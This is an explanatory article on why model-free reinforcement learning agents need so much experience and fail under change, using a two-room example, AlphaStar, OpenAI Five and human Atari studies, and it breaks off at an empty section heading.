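# Sample inefficiency and brittleness of model-free reinforcement learning agents

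## Model-free reinforcement learning and its two reported weaknesses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A model-free agent adjusts its behaviour directly from the results of its actions, without having or learning an explicit description of how its surroundings work. Researchers have trained model-free agents to play Atari video games, control simulated robots, and play the strategy games StarCraft II and Dota 2. DeepMind's StarCraft agent, AlphaStar, and OpenAI's Dota agent, OpenAI Five, both reached the level of top human players in 2019.

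These methods have two reported weaknesses. They need much more experience than a person does to learn the same game, and the trained agents often fail when the game, the map or the opponent changes. The lack of a model may only partly explain these weaknesses, because the agents also explore more or less at random, learn through large neural networks that are hard to train, and usually practise on a narrow range of situations.

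### States, rewards and values

At each step of learning, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment (the game or simulated world) then returns a new state and a number called the reward. In an Atari game, the reward might be the points just scored. In chess or Go, it is normally zero until the end of the game, or episode, when a win gives +1 and a loss gives −1. Often the agent must act on partial observations of the true state, as when a StarCraft map hides the enemy's base.

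The agent's goal is to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. Most methods discount later rewards, multiplying by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Faster routes to the same reward therefore score slightly higher.

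The agent's policy maps its observations to a probability for each action. A value function estimates the expected return, either from a state, V(s), or from taking a particular action in a state and then following the policy, Q(s, a). An agent with good Q values can act by picking the action with the highest Q value. An agent with only V would also need a model to predict which state each action leads to.

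In a small problem, the agent can keep these numbers in a table. There are far too many possible Atari screens and StarCraft positions for a table, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead. The network's adjustable parameters produce an estimate for any input, including those the agent has never encountered.

### Learning without a model

Q-learning corrects one value after every step. Suppose the agent was in state s, took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′. Then:

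Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the action's value, made up of the reward received and the discounted value of the best-rated action in the next state. The bracket is therefore a prediction error, and the learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of that error each update corrects. When the values are stored in a table, they converge to the correct ones provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably over time. To keep trying every action, the agent must sometimes choose one that it doesn't currently rate highest. A common rule, ε-greedy, picks the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one in, say, 10% of cases.

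Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. The basic version, REINFORCE, plays an episode and then applies this update for each action taken:

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ (theta) stands for the policy's parameters and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gave to the action. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. The update moves the parameters far in that direction when the return G is high, barely at all when it is low, and in the opposite direction when it is negative. Over many episodes the better actions become more likely. A single episode gives only a noisy estimate of how good an action was, though, because G also depends on every later action and on chance events in the game. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023), another survey, attributes the sample inefficiency of policy gradients to this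 variance. The usual remedy is to subtract a learned value estimate V(s) from G, so that the update depends on whether the return was better or worse than expected. Methods that pair a policy with a value function in this way are called actor-critic methods.

Neither formula contains or estimates the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, also identifies model-free rules by this absence. The agent samples the environment and uses the results to update its values or action probabilities directly. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes such methods as learning "directly from experience, without an explicit model of the environment". The qualifier "explicit" is needed because a large network may well learn regularities about what tends to follow what. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning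 Doesn't Work Yet*, described model-free learning as almost the same as black-box optimisation, since the agent finds out that one thing gives +1 and another does not, and has to work out the rest.

In reinforcement learning, a model is a function that predicts the next state and the reward. The rules of chess provide one, and an agent can also learn one from recorded steps. A model-based agent can use its model to generate extra training data or to plan. When planning, it predicts the immediate reward and next state for each action, adds the reward from the best continuation, and takes the action with the highest total. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, is a well-known example.

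Models have their own drawbacks. Planning takes computation at every decision, whereas a Q-learner only compares stored numbers. OpenAI's *Part 2*, a 2018 teaching page on kinds of reinforcement learning, also warns that an agent can exploit errors in a learned model, and so perform well in the model but badly in the real environment.

### A fork with two rooms

Suppose an agent starts every episode at a fork. The left room gives a reward of 1 and the right room gives 2. The episode ends in either room, so the Q-learning update reduces to Q ← Q + α (r − Q). After long training, the agent's estimated values are 1 for left and 2 for right, so it goes right.

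Now the right room stops giving a reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded visit lowers the agent's value for going right by a tenth, from 2 to 1.8, then to 1.62, 1.46, 1.31, 1.18, 1.06 and 0.96. Leaving random exploration aside, the agent keeps going right until the seventh visit brings this value below 1, the value of going left. A planner given information about the change replaces the right room's reward of 2 with 0 in its model and goes left immediately.

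The Q-learner adapts more slowly when the reward is further from the choice. If one corridor step separates the fork from the right room, with no discounting, the empty room first lowers the corridor's value. The fork's value falls only on later visits, when the agent updates it from the corridor's reduced value. By the same arithmetic as before, the agent now makes 17 unrewarded visits before it turns left. The original learning is delayed in the same way. If all values start at zero, the first reward of 2 raises the corridor's value to 0.2 and leaves the fork's value at zero. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, a paper on human and animal learning, calls model-free learning statistically inefficient because it discards information about specific outcomes and has to pass its predictions back from each state to the one before.

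The basic policy gradient has a different problem at this fork. It multiplies each update by the return, which is 0 in the empty room, so an unrewarded visit changes nothing. If training left the agent turning right 99% of the time, its policy won't start shifting toward the left until it happens to turn left, which takes a hundred episodes on average. Subtracting a value estimate from the return helps, because a return of 0 when the estimate is 2 then counts as a bad result.

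The example gives the planner an advantage because somebody told it about the change. A planner that has to discover the change by itself may be no quicker to notice. If its model stores the plain average of a hundred earlier visits with a reward of 2 each, it needs more than a hundred unrewarded visits before the average drops below 1. The model only spares the planner the wait for the new value to spread from the room back to the fork. The Q-learner's slowness also comes partly from its learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, it would switch after one unrewarded visit to the room in the version without a corridor. However, if the room's rewards varied by chance, the agent's estimate would then be whatever reward it last received there.

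Psychologists have long used changes of this kind to tell planning from habit in animals and people. They train a subject, alter what an outcome is worth, and watch whether the subject's earlier choices adjust before it repeats the whole sequence. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* distinguishes the two kinds of learning by whether the subject reasons through the sequence of steps, but acknowledges that other researchers define the distinction differently. The change can also affect the route, such as swapping the rooms behind the two doors, and *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* tested people on both versions. Humans and animals generally manage such tasks, though not always, according to *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*. Drummond and Niv (2024) give the everyday example of someone who has moved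 house but takes the turn to the old address.

### Sample efficiency and brittleness

Sample efficiency is how well an agent performs for a given amount of interaction with its environment. The seven or seventeen visits are a small example of poor sample efficiency. Irpan reported that one of the best Atari agents of 2017 needed about 83 hours of play to reach a human-level median score on games that most people pick up within minutes.

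Sample efficiency is different from computation or elapsed time, and large training runs trade one against another. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared early training of OpenAI Five with batches of about 123,000 and 983,000 steps per update. The run with the larger batch reached the same skill sooner, in roughly 2.5 times fewer updates. But each update used eight times as much data, so that run needed about three times as much experience.

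The agent's persistence in walking to an empty room illustrates the other weakness, brittleness. Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a change that leaves the task no harder, or only slightly harder, for a person. A situation is out-of-distribution if it differs from those that training made likely, whether in appearance, rules, layout or the behaviour of opponents. The Q-learner in the example recovers because it keeps learning. Many tests of trained agents are zero-shot, meaning that the agent meets the new situation with no further training. In such a test, the Q-learner would turn right forever.

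Some changes would make the planner fail too. If the agent identifies places by their appearance and somebody repaints the walls of the fork, the repainted fork has no entry in the Q-learner's table, or in the planner's model if that model is a table of the same places. A model helps with changes that it can represent, but having one does not by itself enable an agent to recognise a familiar place in new colours.

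### Learning from one's own data and from other data

Model-free methods also differ in which data they can learn from. Suppose the fork has its original rewards again, with an entrance hall in front of it and still no discounting. The agent walks from the hall to the fork, then turns left to explore. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, moves the hall's value towards 1, because its update uses the action the agent actually took next. Q-learning moves it towards 2, the value of the best action available. SARSA is on-policy, which means that it learns only from data the current policy produces and learns the value of that policy, including its exploratory actions. Q-learning is off-policy and can also learn from data produced by an older policy, another agent or a person. The basic policy gradient is on-policy, because its formula is correct only for actions the current policy chose.

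Off-policy learning matters for sample efficiency because it lets an agent store experience and use it repeatedly. Plain model-free algorithms throw each sample away after one use. Plaat describes this as a problem of model-free methods, which is too broad, because the Atari agent DQN combined Q-learning with a store of past steps as early as 2013. At the fork, replaying one empty visit seven times would have the same effect as seven visits. However, the store would also contain many older visits on which the right room gave a reward of 2, and replaying those would raise the value again. According to OpenAI, Q-learning methods reuse data better when they work, but policy-gradient methods tend to be more stable.

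### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five as impure cases

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, two of the best-known model-free agents, both used actor-critic methods, which learn a policy and a value function together. OpenAI Five learned almost on-policy, from games played moments earlier. AlphaStar learned off-policy from replayed games, correcting for differences between the policy that played them and the current one.

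Both also had a recurrent memory, so their actions depended on earlier observations as well as the latest one. This blurs the contrast at the fork. Suppose an agent with memory trains on long episodes in which it returns to the fork many times and the room with the reward varies. It could learn to go left after finding the right-hand room empty once, and making that switch would require no parameter change and no explicit model.

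AlphaStar learned from human games as well as by trial and error. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained the network to imitate human players from recorded games. Imitation alone produced an agent that ranked above 84% of human players. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the agent was penalized for straying from the imitated policy and, in some of its training, rewarded for following strategies drawn from human games. In a simplified test on one map, agents with all these uses of human data reached a rating of 1,540 and agents without any human data reached 149, on a scale where a player that never acts scores 0.

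OpenAI Five learned by playing against current and past copies of itself, but hand-written scripts handled part of the game. These scripts determined the order in which the heroes (the characters a team controls) bought items and gained abilities, determined which items to hold in reserve, and steered the team's single courier unit. The developers also used their knowledge of Dota to add rewards for intermediate events such as collecting resources.

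These details affect how to read the evidence on both weaknesses. A count of AlphaStar's own games leaves out the human games it first learned from, so it probably understates how many games it would have needed to learn from scratch. If OpenAI Five bought the wrong items against an unusual opponent, the fault could lie in a script that training would not have changed.

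## How much experience the game-playing systems used

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five learned from far more game time than a person could play in a lifetime. The totals range from about 200 to 45,000 years, depending on the system, the version and how the time is counted.

### AlphaStar's two versions

DeepMind presented two versions of AlphaStar in 2019, with different training budgets. The first had beaten two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. It played only one of StarCraft's three races, on a single map. After imitating human games, its agents played each other in a league for 14 days. New agents started as copies of existing ones and continued learning. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), each agent used 16 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) and experienced up to 200 years of real-time play, or about 14 years a day. The league as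 a whole played more.

The second version, which Vinyals and colleagues described in *Nature*, played all three races on several maps and saw the game through a camera view similar to a human player's. It first imitated 971,000 human games, all by players in the top 22%. Twelve agents then trained side by side for 44 days, with 32 TPUs each. Three were main agents, one for each race, and the other nine were "exploiters", which trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. At intervals the system saved a frozen copy of an agent as an opponent for the others. Most of the league's almost 900 players were these copies rather than separately trained agents.

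Vinyals and colleagues gave no total in years of play, but their figures allow an estimate. Each agent's training machine processed about 50,000 steps a second and used all data twice, which suggests about 25,000 new steps a second. A step covered 0.369 seconds of game time on average. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, to which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied at length, multiplies these numbers:

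12 agents × 25,000 steps per second × 0.369 seconds × 44 days ≈ 13,300 years

This comes to about 1,100 years for each agent. If the 50,000 steps were all new, both figures double. Either reading is compatible with each agent's 16,000 simultaneous matches, which would have had to run at roughly 0.6 times normal speed for the lower figures or 1.2 times for the higher ones.

The better figure, 1,100 or 13,300 years, depends on the purpose. The smaller figure counts the games that one main agent learned from, while the larger one also includes the training the exploiters needed before they could expose that agent's weaknesses. The human games add about 18 years, assuming ten minutes per game.

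After 27 of the 44 days of training, the main agents already ranked in the top 0.5% of human players, and the remaining 17 days took them into the top 0.2%. The 27-day rating may be too low, because the team had to stop the test while the rating was still rising.

### OpenAI Five and its rerun

OpenAI Five started with random parameters and learned without human games. It played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past versions. OpenAI (2018) reported that it played 180 years of games a day, using 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told The Verge in June 2018 that the agent wandered around the map at first and picked up basic skills after a couple of hours. At 180 years a day, two hours of training amount to 15 years of play.

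In August 2018 the agent lost to professionals at The International, Dota's main annual tournament, after about 10,000 years of play. It beat the world champions, Team OG, in April 2019, after about 45,000 years of play over ten months. OpenAI (2019) attributed the difference to eight times as much training compute. The agent averaged 250 years of play a day over what Berner and colleagues counted as 180 days of training. The rest of the ten months went on restarts and returns to earlier versions.

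The 45,000 years are years of game time. The same network controlled all five heroes in a team, so counting each hero's experience separately would give 225,000 years.

Berner and colleagues put the total computation at 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion calculations a second for a day, so the run took about 7 × 10²² calculations.

Much of this training was on earlier versions of the agent and the game. During the ten months, OpenAI changed the network, its inputs and its rewards, and Valve, the company behind Dota 2, kept updating the game. Instead of starting again after each change, the developers transferred the trained network to the new version, a procedure they called surgery and performed more than twenty times. To measure whether surgery had increased or reduced the training needed, they then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch using only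 the final versions of the agent and the game.

Rerun was trained with 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of computation, a fifth of the amount used for OpenAI Five, and won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. It was still improving when the developers stopped training it. They reported that the training took two months, but the dates they gave are less than four weeks apart.

Rerun is therefore a better guide than OpenAI Five to how much experience the method needed in Dota. Berner and colleagues didn't report Rerun's game time. If game time were proportional to computation, Rerun would have needed about 9,000 years. The true figure may be lower, because OpenAI Five began with a smaller network that used less computation per game. By OpenAI's figures, the first 10,000 years took about 100 petaflop/s-days and the next 35,000 took about 700. At this later rate, Rerun's computation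 would have been enough for 7,500 years. However, Rerun started with settings that OpenAI had found during the long original run, and neither estimate includes the experience used to find them.

### The standard Atari budgets

Researchers usually train an Atari agent on 200 million frames of each game. The games run at 60 frames a second, so this is 926 hours, or about 39 days, of continuous play. (*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) gives the figure as 38.6 "hours", but the unit should be days.) An agent normally acts on every fourth frame, so 200 million frames amount to 50 million steps.

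The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 steps per game, a five-hundredth of the usual number. These steps cover 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. DeepMind's human tester had a similar amount of practice, two hours per game, before setting the scores that researchers use as the human reference. On the benchmark's 26 games, the model-based agent EfficientZero V2 has a median score of 1.29, where 0 is random play and 1 is the human reference.

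The following table puts the budgets on one scale. The AlphaStar rows leave out the human games.

| Training run | Game time | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, January 2019, one agent | up to 200 years | 1.75 million |
| AlphaStar, *Nature* version, one agent | about 1,100 years (estimate) | 9.7 million |
| OpenAI Five | about 45,000 years | 394 million |
| Rerun | 7,500 to 9,000 years (estimate) | 66 to 79 million |
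| Atari, usual budget, one game | 39 days | 926 |
| Atari 100k, one game | under 2 hours | 1.85 |

### Saving time rather than experience

These totals are the amounts of experience the developers used, which may be well above the minimum needed. Simulated play is easy to generate, and the engineers mostly tried to shorten training time. OpenAI, for example, ran its training games at about half of normal speed because its machines could then run slightly more than twice as many games in parallel. At 250 years a day, the system collected experience about 91,000 times faster than a person playing day and night. Its large batches also shortened training but required more games.

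Dorner found that the largest training runs in Atari research grew from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion a few years later, or from 39 days to almost 48 years of play. Yet training times fell. DQN took 9.5 days to train on 200 million frames, while R2D2, a later model-free agent, took five days to train on 37.5 billion, and the model-based MuZero took 12 hours to train on 20 billion.

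Over the same years, researchers found methods that needed less experience. Dorner compared published learning curves and estimated that the number of frames needed to match DQN's median score halved about every 11 months. Scores rose about twice as fast with unlimited frames as with a limit of 200 million. Dorner took this to mean that roughly half of the progress came from using more frames, and the rest from better algorithms and more computation. The fact that a method was trained on many frames is therefore weak evidence that it needed that many.

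Agents cannot gather experience this easily outside simulations. OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that the amount of experience it used can be impractical in the real world, and named reducing it as a next challenge for reinforcement learning.

### How fast people learn the same games

Brockman estimated that a person needs 12,000 to 20,000 hours of play to become a Dota professional. OpenAI Five played 394 million hours, which is 20,000 to 33,000 times as many, and Rerun played an estimated 3,000 to 7,000 times as many. Brockman's remark that the bots played 100 human lifetimes a day is based on the same estimate. By a lifetime he meant a professional's hours of practice, since the 180 years the bots played each day equal only a little over two ordinary lifetimes.

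The comparison is also rough because OpenAI Five learned to play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, so it had less to learn than the professionals did. However, professionals also learn from guides, team-mates and other people's matches, so their hours of play understate their experience.

Atari games allow a more careful comparison because researchers can watch people learn them from the start. In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited people online to play one of four Atari games for at least 15 minutes. The participants had never played their game before, and the researchers told them only which keys to use. The researchers compared them with a DDQN, an improved version of DQN. They chose two games in which people outperform even a fully trained DDQN (Frostbite and Venture) and two in which the DDQN ends up ahead (Amidar and Stargunner).

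People scored better than random play within the first minute. Within 15 minutes, they reached the level of DeepMind's human tester in three of the four games and had made substantial progress toward it in the fourth, Amidar. In all four, they took only a few minutes to pass the score the DDQN reached after 115 hours of play (25 million frames). If "a few minutes" means five, the DDQN used over a thousand times as much experience. The comparison with the tester slightly favors the participants, because each of their scores is the best they had reached so far, while the tester's is an average over 20 games.

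Tsividis and colleagues conceded that this comparison is unfair, because people already have a working visual system and the DDQN has to learn to see. They therefore also compared how fast each improved from the same score, so that the DDQN had already learned something about the screen. In their main results, the DDQN took 69 hours of play to get from its score at 10 million frames to its score at 25 million, while people passed both scores within minutes. But equal scores don't guarantee equally good vision, because an agent can score points by reacting to a few patterns while making little sense of the rest of the screen.

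### What people already know

To find out why people learn so quickly, Tsividis and colleagues had groups play Frostbite, a game in which the player jumps between ice floes and builds an igloo, under different conditions. One group played with the birds, fish and other creatures blurred into generic blobs. They averaged 417 points in their first game, against 356 for people with the normal screen, a difference that was not statistically significant. Another group read the instruction manual first and averaged 1,848. A third group watched somebody else play for a minute and a half before playing and averaged 1,144.

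So players benefited a lot from knowing the rules but hardly at all from knowing what a fish is. However, the blurring was mild, and players could still recognise the water, the floes and the igloo, and see separate objects moving about.

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a simple platform game and made versions that hid different cues. According to the LessWrong post, one version replaced ladders, keys and enemies with plain blocks. Others added distracting objects, covered the background with textures that hid where a player could walk or climb, made things with the same function look different, or turned the game on its side. Hiding the main cues about objects together raised the time people needed to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising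 moves.

Both experiments suggest that general expectations matter more than knowledge of particular things. People expect the screen to contain objects and expect things that look alike to behave alike. Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game of this kind. Hiding the objects' identities or the usable surfaces hardly affected the agent, presumably because it had never relied on such knowledge, but it learned more slowly when similar things no longer looked similar.

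The LessWrong post uses these results to argue that most comparisons between people and deep learning are unfair. A person who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent almost two decades learning how objects move and how other people behave, and also starts with whatever evolution supplied. On this view, the 30 hours briefly adjust a system that is already trained, whereas the usual reinforcement learning agent starts from random parameters. The amount of experience a learner needs would then depend more on what it already knows than on how it learns.

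Byrnes agreed that comparing the driver's 30 hours with a self-driving car's training data is unfair, but replied that a fair comparison would still favour the person. He argued that no known general learning algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds with videos and books. The post's author thought it more likely than not that a much larger EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has tested this, and the author accepted that some ideas for reusing a learned model in new situations are still missing.

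Byrnes also doubted that the quantity of a person's sensory data explains much. He roughly estimated that over 99% of this data is visual, yet people born blind are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that need sight. This is a good objection to explanations based on the amount of sensory input, but it doesn't settle how much people inherit.

By the age of 18, a person has been awake for about 105,000 hours, over a hundred times the usual budget for one Atari game. Earlier experience could therefore explain all of the human advantage at Atari. Hours of earlier experience alone can't explain the advantage in Dota, because adding all 105,000 to a professional's 20,000 hours of practice still leaves OpenAI Five with over 3,000 times as much experience, and Rerun with over 500 times. OpenAI Five also didn't have to learn to see, because it received the positions, health and other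 properties of the units as a list of numbers. The comparison is rough, since a person may learn more from an hour of childhood than from an hour of Dota, and it leaves out inherited knowledge.

The effect Dubey and colleagues found is too small to explain the Atari results. Hiding visual cues made their players more than ten times slower, while the Atari gap is more than a thousandfold. But the games differ, and even the players with hidden cues could still see, had a sense of space and understood that objects persist.

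Prior knowledge is also hard to separate from the use of a model. Tsividis and colleagues suspected that the manual helped because it let people build a model of the game and plan with it. They later built a program on a similar idea, described in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). A commenter on the LessWrong post cited this paper as evidence that built-in assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals can make reinforcement learning almost as sample-efficient as people in Atari-style games. But the program also learns a model and plans with it, so its sample efficiency can't be credited to the built-in assumptions alone.

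## How little an agent learns from one game

OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in a typical 45-minute game of Dota 2, and at the end it either won or lost. A game of chess usually lasts about 80 moves and a game of Go about 150. An agent has to work out which of its decisions caused the result, which is known as the credit assignment problem. This is one reason the game-playing agents needed centuries of play. Another is exploration, since an agent can't learn that a strategy works until it has tried it.

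### Telling a good choice from luck

Suppose an agent faces the same choice once in every game, and that one option wins 51% of games while the other wins 50%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the result of an even game has a standard deviation of 0.5. After n games with each option, the difference between the two measured win rates therefore has a standard error of √(0.5/n). For the true difference to equal two standard errors:

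0.01 = 2 √(0.5 / n), which gives n = 20,000

To detect a one-point difference in win rate between two options, the agent needs 20,000 games with each, and those 40,000 games take about 3.4 years of continuous play. Even then, the measured difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. The number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so a ten-point difference takes 200 games with each option and a tenth-of-a-point difference takes two million.

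This calculation doesn't mean that OpenAI Five needed 40,000 games for each of its decisions, because every game tests all of them at once. The agent also meets many similar situations in a single game, and its network responds to them in similar ways. A slightly better habit can therefore apply hundreds of times per game and change the win rate much more than a single decision would. But the calculation also leaves out a disadvantage, which is that the agent's policy and its opponents keep changing during training, so older results become less relevant.

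### Where noise enters the policy gradient

The basic policy gradient multiplies the update for each action by the return G. If the only reward is the final result and there is no discounting, G is the same for every action in the game. After a win, the agent makes all 20,000 of its actions more likely, including its mistakes, and after a loss it makes all of them less likely.

The choice between options that win 51% and 50% of the time shows how much noise this adds. Suppose the agent picks each option half the time, G is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the parameter θ is the log-odds of picking the better option. The gradient term ∇ log π is then +0.5 when the agent picks the better option and −0.5 when it picks the other. Before scaling by the learning rate, each game moves θ up or down by 0.5. θ moves up, which is the right direction, after a win with the better option or a loss with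 the worse one, and these make up 50.5% of games.

So out of 1,000 games, about 505 push θ the right way and 495 push it the wrong way. The average push is 0.005 in the right direction, a hundredth of the size of a single push. The expected movement again takes 40,000 games to reach twice its standard deviation.

Subtracting a baseline, the value estimate V(s), from the return removes some of this noise. Suppose the agent makes the choice late in the game, when it is far ahead and wins 90% of the time. The expected return is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a win now counts as +0.2 and a loss as −1.8. The average push doesn't change, because the subtraction affects both options equally and cancels out. But the average square of the return after subtraction is 0.36 instead of 1, so the agent needs only about 36% as many games to detect the same difference.

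At the start of an even game, the baseline V(s) is close to 0, so subtracting it changes almost nothing. The baseline accounts for what happened before a decision, but it can't remove the noise from the thousands of decisions and chance events that follow.

### Replacing the rest of the game with an estimate

To reduce the noise from later events, the agent can stop counting actual results after a few steps and use its value function instead. In the most extreme version it looks only one step ahead:

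δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

This is the prediction error for one step. If the action led to a position that the value function rates more highly than expected, δ is positive and the action becomes more likely. The calculation doesn't include the rest of the game, so it is much less noisy.

However, the update is now only as accurate as the value function. If V overrates positions with a large army, for example, the agent will learn to build armies that don't help it win, and averaging over more games won't correct the mistake. Statisticians call this systematic error bias, as opposed to variance, which is the random scatter of an estimate. The value function also has to learn from wins and losses, so the original detection problem remains, but it is easier because many different decisions lead to similar positions, and all of those games help to estimate the same value.

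Generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, is a compromise between the full result and the one-step estimate. It adds up the prediction errors of successive steps with shrinking weights:

A = δ₀ + (γλ) δ₁ + (γλ)² δ₂ + …

A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average. When λ (lambda) is 0, A is just the one-step error. When λ is 1, the value estimates for later positions cancel out, leaving the full discounted return minus V(s). Setting λ between 0 and 1 trades bias against variance.

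Berner and colleagues used a λ of 0.95 for OpenAI Five. At that setting, the weight halves about every 14 steps, or just under two seconds of Dota. The agent could therefore learn about slower consequences, such as the benefit of controlling part of the map, only through changes in its value function. Because the weight fell so quickly, the game machines could also send their data every 256 steps, about 34 seconds of play, instead of waiting for the game to end.

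### A value function that sees both sides

AlphaStar provides the clearest evidence that the quality of the value function matters. StarCraft hides most of the enemy's units, so a player can make a good attack and lose to an army it couldn't see. A value function given only the player's observations can't distinguish this bad luck from a bad decision. Vinyals and colleagues therefore gave AlphaStar's value function the opponent's observations as well. The policy never received this information, and the value function was needed only during training.

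In a simplified test on one map, agents trained against a fixed set of opponents. They won 82% of their games on average when the value function included the opponent's information, and 22% when it didn't. The player's own information and the rules were the same in both cases, so the gap comes from how well the agents learned from their games. But the test limited training to ten billion steps, and agents without the extra information might have caught up later.

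Two other changes to the learning rule helped. With only V-trace, AlphaStar's correction for off-policy learning, agents won 49% of their games. Leaving out this correction when updating the value function raised this to 73%. Vinyals and colleagues explained that the uncorrected update adds bias but reduces variance.

The second change, the upgoing policy update, raised the win rate from 73% to 82%. It evaluates each action by the actual course of the game for as long as the agent's next action is at least as good as expected. When the agent makes a worse move, the update uses the value estimate from that point instead. This keeps it from penalizing a good early decision for a later blunder.

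### How far ahead the agent looks

Discounting also reduces variance, because events in the distant future contribute less to the return. Its cost is that the agent may learn to be short-sighted. Berner and colleagues measured how far ahead their agent looked by its horizon:

H = T / (1 − γ)

Here T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. A reward one horizon away counts for about 37% of its full value. With a horizon of 180 seconds, which the developers used for much of the early training, a reward 45 minutes away counts for about three ten-millionths of its full value. At the start of a game that long, winning or losing has almost no effect on the discounted return that the agent is trained to maximize.

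Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled agent, which had trained with a horizon of 180 seconds, using different horizons. Agents with longer horizons won more often against the starting version, up to the longest horizons tested, between 6 and 12 minutes, though the gains shrank towards the end of that range. Many researchers had expected less from a standard policy-gradient method. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that its own researchers had generally believed long time horizons would require fundamentally new techniques.

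The experiment tested an agent that already played well, so it doesn't show that a long horizon helps a beginner. The longest horizons also weren't essential, since Rerun overtook the final OpenAI Five with a horizon of 360 seconds, while OpenAI Five's had reached 840.

### Rewards along the way

An agent that can't look ahead to the end of the game needs rewards before then. Developers call adding these rewards reward shaping. OpenAI Five received small rewards for gaining gold and experience, larger ones for destroying buildings, and penalties for losing heroes. Winning the game was worth 5 points, less than the 6 points for destroying an enemy barracks. Teams earn more gold and kill more units as the game goes on, so the developers also scaled down every reward except the one for winning by 40% for each ten minutes of game time. Otherwise, the agent would have concentrated on the later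 stages.

To test how much shaped rewards helped, OpenAI trained its earlier one-against-one bot with a reward only for winning or losing. Training was about ten times slower and partly stalled midway. The bot reached a skill rating of 70, roughly the level of a semi-professional, while the best bot with shaped rewards reached 90.

Berner and colleagues repeated the test with full teams of five. The win/loss agent reached a rating of 155, above a hand-written program rated about 105, but it needed far more experience than the agent with shaped rewards. The ratings from the two tests aren't comparable, because the games and the reference players differed. The win/loss agent played the early game less effectively but learned to coordinate fights later. The developers had to raise its horizon from 180 seconds to an hour, because otherwise the result of a game would have had little effect on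 its learning. Its slower learning may therefore come from the longer horizon as well as from the missing rewards.

So an agent can learn from the final result alone, but it needs a lot of experience. OpenAI also described a small accidental example. Its developers had given the one-against-one bot a special reward for creep blocking, a technique in which a player slows their own side's minor units by walking in front of them. An employee later left a two-against-two agent training while he was on holiday, and it learned the same technique without the reward.

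Shaped rewards can mislead an agent, because they steer it towards what the developers think is good play. One form of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but OpenAI Five's rewards only loosely followed it. A bug also gave the version that first beat amateur teams a large penalty for reaching level 25.

Playing in a team adds another credit problem, since a hero may receive a reward for something a team-mate did. The developers controlled this with a setting called team spirit, τ (tau):

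reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

A hero who earns 1 point keeps all of it at a team spirit of 0, while at a team spirit of 1 each of the five heroes gets 0.2. The team wins or loses together, so full sharing matches the real goal, but it also adds noise from the other four heroes to each hero's reward. Berner and colleagues found that, within early training, a team spirit of 0 worked best at first and 0.5 worked best once the agents were more skilled. They raised Rerun's team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 during training.

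### Averaging over more games

The most direct way to reduce noise is to average each update over more data. Rerun used 983,040 steps for each update, about as many as one team plays in 49 full games. That is far fewer than the 40,000 games in the earlier example, but each update changes the policy only slightly, and the remaining noise partly cancels out over many updates. Rerun had made about 1.7 million updates by its 42nd day of training.

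As mentioned earlier, increasing the batch size eightfold let the agent reach the same skill in about 2.5 times fewer updates, using about 3.2 times as many samples. If the updates had been so noisy that the agent needed all of the extra data, the number of updates should have fallen about eightfold, as Berner and colleagues had hoped. The smaller speedup suggests that the smaller batches often gave a good enough update direction early in training. At that stage, good play probably differs from bad in a few basic habits that have large effects on the results.

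The speedup was greater at higher skill levels, which fits this explanation, since the remaining improvements would be smaller and harder to detect. But the runs covered only about the first week of training, up to a rating of 175, while OpenAI Five eventually passed 250. The developers also used the same learning rate and other settings for all batch sizes, although the larger batches might have worked better with different ones. The factor of 3.2 therefore applies to early training with these settings, and it could be smaller later on.

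### Finding a reward in the first place

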